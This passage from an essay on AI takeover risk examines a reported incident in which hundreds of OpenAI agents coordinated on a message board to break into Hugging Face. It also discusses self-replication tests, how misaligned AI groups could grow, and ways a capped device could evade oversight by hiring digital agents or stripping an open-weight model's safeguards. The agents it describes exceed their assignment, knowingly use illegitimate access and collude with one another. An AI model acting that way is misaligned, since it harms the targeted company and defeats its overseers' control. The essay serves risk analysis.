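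Much of the difference seems to have come from the agents' circumstances. An agent with a solvable exercise had less reason to cheat, and one that never found the message board couldn't join the others. Agents in similar circumstances behaved much more alike. Of 533 agents that had been on the board for at least four hours when the attack began, over 90% quickly took part, though some may have done so only briefly. They did this even though agents often recognised that the attack was outside their assignment. One agent judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another decided not to restart or delete Hugging Face's machines, but kept using access that it knew was illegitimate.

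In terms of the correlation model, the agents probably had nearly the same tendencies, and their situations determined whether they acted on them. A developer could therefore watch thousands of copies behave well and still not know what they would do in a situation none of them had faced.

The agents' similarity may also have helped them cooperate. Wijk and colleagues noticed that agents often understood very short messages at once, and suggest that the agents shared context because they were instances of the same or similar models working on similar tasks. Many helped others to their own disadvantage. Some risked failing their own exercise to collect information that only the other agents could use, and the investigators saw no sign of agents leaving the work to others. Hardware-bound devices that learned separately would have less in common and might need longer to understand and trust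 each other, though people who were educated separately can learn to work together, as they do in companies and armies.

Even the nearly identical agents sometimes interfered with each other. They overwrote shared files and ignored each other's requests to wait, and one accidentally impersonated another. The records were so long that the investigators had to rely on GPT-5.6 Sol to read most of them. They warn that it may have exaggerated how well the agents coordinated or described their motives too charitably.

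The incident is some evidence about how many AIs it takes to do serious damage. Several hundred agents, a small share of those running, were enough to break into a well-known technology company, and single agents made the main breakthroughs. The few thousand misaligned devices that separate training would almost guarantee could do that much harm. The incident is poor evidence about whether AIs would try to take over, because the agents were trying to pass a test.

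### How a misaligned group could grow

The group of agents on the message board grew without its members copying themselves. Three hours after the first message, 53 agents were using the board, and within five days about 1,200 had used it. OpenAI had started all of them for its own purposes. A device cap would limit how many AIs could be recruited, but it wouldn't slow recruitment among devices already in use, provided they could communicate.

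A population of digital AIs could also grow if its members copied themselves. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) tests four abilities a model would need to do this: obtaining its own weights, installing itself on new computers, acquiring the money or computing power to run the copies, and keeping control of those computers without being shut down.

Models' success rate on these tests rose from under 5% to over 60% in two years, according to Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK's AISI finds*. AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report* stresses that the improvement was only in controlled, simplified environments. The institute considered the models unlikely to succeed in real conditions, partly because they struggled to gain and keep access to new computers. It also had no evidence of a model trying to replicate without being told to.

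Doing well on separate tests is much easier than completing the whole process. As an illustration, if a model had a 60% chance of managing each of the four steps, and the chances were independent, it would manage all four only

$$0.6^4\approx13\%$$

of the time. That is less reassuring than it looks, because every copy that succeeded could try again. A digital group grows if each member makes more than one working copy, on average, before someone shuts it down.

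AISI's report covers models released up to October 2025, and developers have since released much more capable ones. Vermes's *Rogue's Gallery* discusses a METR study from February and March 2026, in which METR expected rogue deployments (AIs running without their developers' permission) to become substantially harder to stop within months.

Computing power would eventually limit the growth of a digital group. By the earlier calculation, 1% of the AI chips in operation at the end of 2025 could have done the work of about 2.3 million people. A participant in the discussion of *AI 2027 rogue replication timeline*, a fictional scenario about AIs that copy themselves, also expects a few million instances at most, because a model with roughly human abilities would be too large to run more copies. Both figures depend on guesses about how much hardware such a group could obtain, and the limit would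 rise as companies built more chips.

Every step would be harder for a hardware-bound AI. It would have to extract what it had learned, find a compatible device instead of using any rented server, and correct or train that device. To keep its new members, it would also have to maintain physical control of them.

Suppose a digital group doubles every week, a rate invented for illustration, and a hardware-bound group doubles every quarter, as in the earlier example of devices teaching each other. If each group starts with one member, after 13 weeks the digital group has about 8,000 members and the hardware-bound group has two. If people took three months to notice a problem in the hardware-bound group and agree on what to do, they would still be dealing with two devices.

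Teaching is the closest that a hardware-bound AI comes to copying itself, and it could be faster than this. If a misaligned device taught ten pupils in three months, all of them adopted its aims, and every member of the group then took ten more pupils each quarter, after a year the group would have

$$11^4=14{,}641$$

members. Developers would have to supply more than 14,000 new devices and let the whole group teach, whereas in the earlier example only a tenth of devices were teachers. They could prevent this by testing teachers more strictly than other devices and giving each pupil several unrelated teachers.

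People could also destroy a hardware-bound AI more thoroughly. It can't escape over a network, and if there is no master file, destroying the device destroys what it learned. But a hardware-bound group might be harder to find. Karnofsky notes that people could attack the few sites that hold most servers, which is why the AIs in his scenario need somewhere safe to run. If each device used the 30 watts Hinton hoped for, a hundred of them would use 3 kilowatts, about as much as an electric kettle, and could run in an ordinary basement.

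### Influence without numbers

A headcount is a poor measure of how much power a group of AIs has. On OpenAI's message board, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments while it was active. When Wijk and colleagues picked 30 agents at random, 9 had received work that originated with that agent. They also identified eleven main coordinators of the attack on Hugging Face, all of which had stopped running by early 12 July. Activity on the board then fell sharply, though many other agents had also stopped, and the attack hadn't produced the information they wanted.

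Still, having many agents probably helped. Wijk and colleagues believe the group reached milestones that a single agent of similar ability would not have reached, even with a very long run. Some of the group's experiments were impossible for a single agent because they risked ending the run of whichever agent tried them. A few coordinators directed the work, but they needed many others to carry it out.

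The damage a misaligned device could do also depends on what it controls. One that runs part of an electricity grid could do more damage than a thousand in household appliances. Karnofsky expects companies to give AIs control of robots, vehicles and perhaps weapons because it is profitable. Scarce devices would go to the most valuable work, which would often carry the most responsibility. A low cap might therefore produce fewer misaligned AIs but put a larger share of them in important positions.

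The cap also does not address the older argument about superintelligence. If one device could design a weapon that no government could defend against, limiting the number of devices to a few thousand would not help much.

### Using digital AI

If digital AI also exists, a hardware-bound AI with a network connection could get around the cap by giving work to digital agents. It couldn't copy itself, but it could make plans and pay for digital instances to carry out those plans, as many as it could afford. One agent on OpenAI's message board organised hundreds of others without owning them or being able to force them to help.

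The cost could be modest. At GPT-5's price of 1 to 10 dollars for an hour's debugging, a misaligned device could buy 170,000 to 1.7 million hours of such work by diverting a year's earnings under a tight cap (about 1.7 million dollars in the earlier example). That equals a year's work by 85 to 850 people, at 2,000 hours each. A tighter cap would raise each device's earnings and so let it buy more work.

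The agents might refuse, or report what the device was doing. The July incident suggests that many would go along with a plan they recognised as improper, but OpenAI had switched off the filters that usually screen GPT-5.6 Sol's cybersecurity work. Wijk and colleagues think those filters would probably have blocked many of the actions in the attack. A company that sells access to its model can also watch for suspicious customers and cut them off.

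A misaligned device could avoid this kind of supervision by running an open-weight model, which anyone can download. In 2025, AISI estimated that such models were only four to eight months behind the best proprietary ones. The device would still need to rent or steal chips, but it could switch off the model's safeguards or retrain it to be more obedient. Its workforce could then grow as fast as any other digital population, regardless of the limit on hardware-bound devices.

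A misaligned device could also try to distil itself into a digital successor that shared its aims. But it would face the same problem as its developers, because a network that gives the same answers in training may still have different aims. A mistake would create a competitor that, unlike the device, could multiply. A cautious device might put off training a successor until it understood how to control one. In the meantime, it could hire ordinary digital agents, each of which could do one small, harmless-looking part of a plan without sharing the device's aims.
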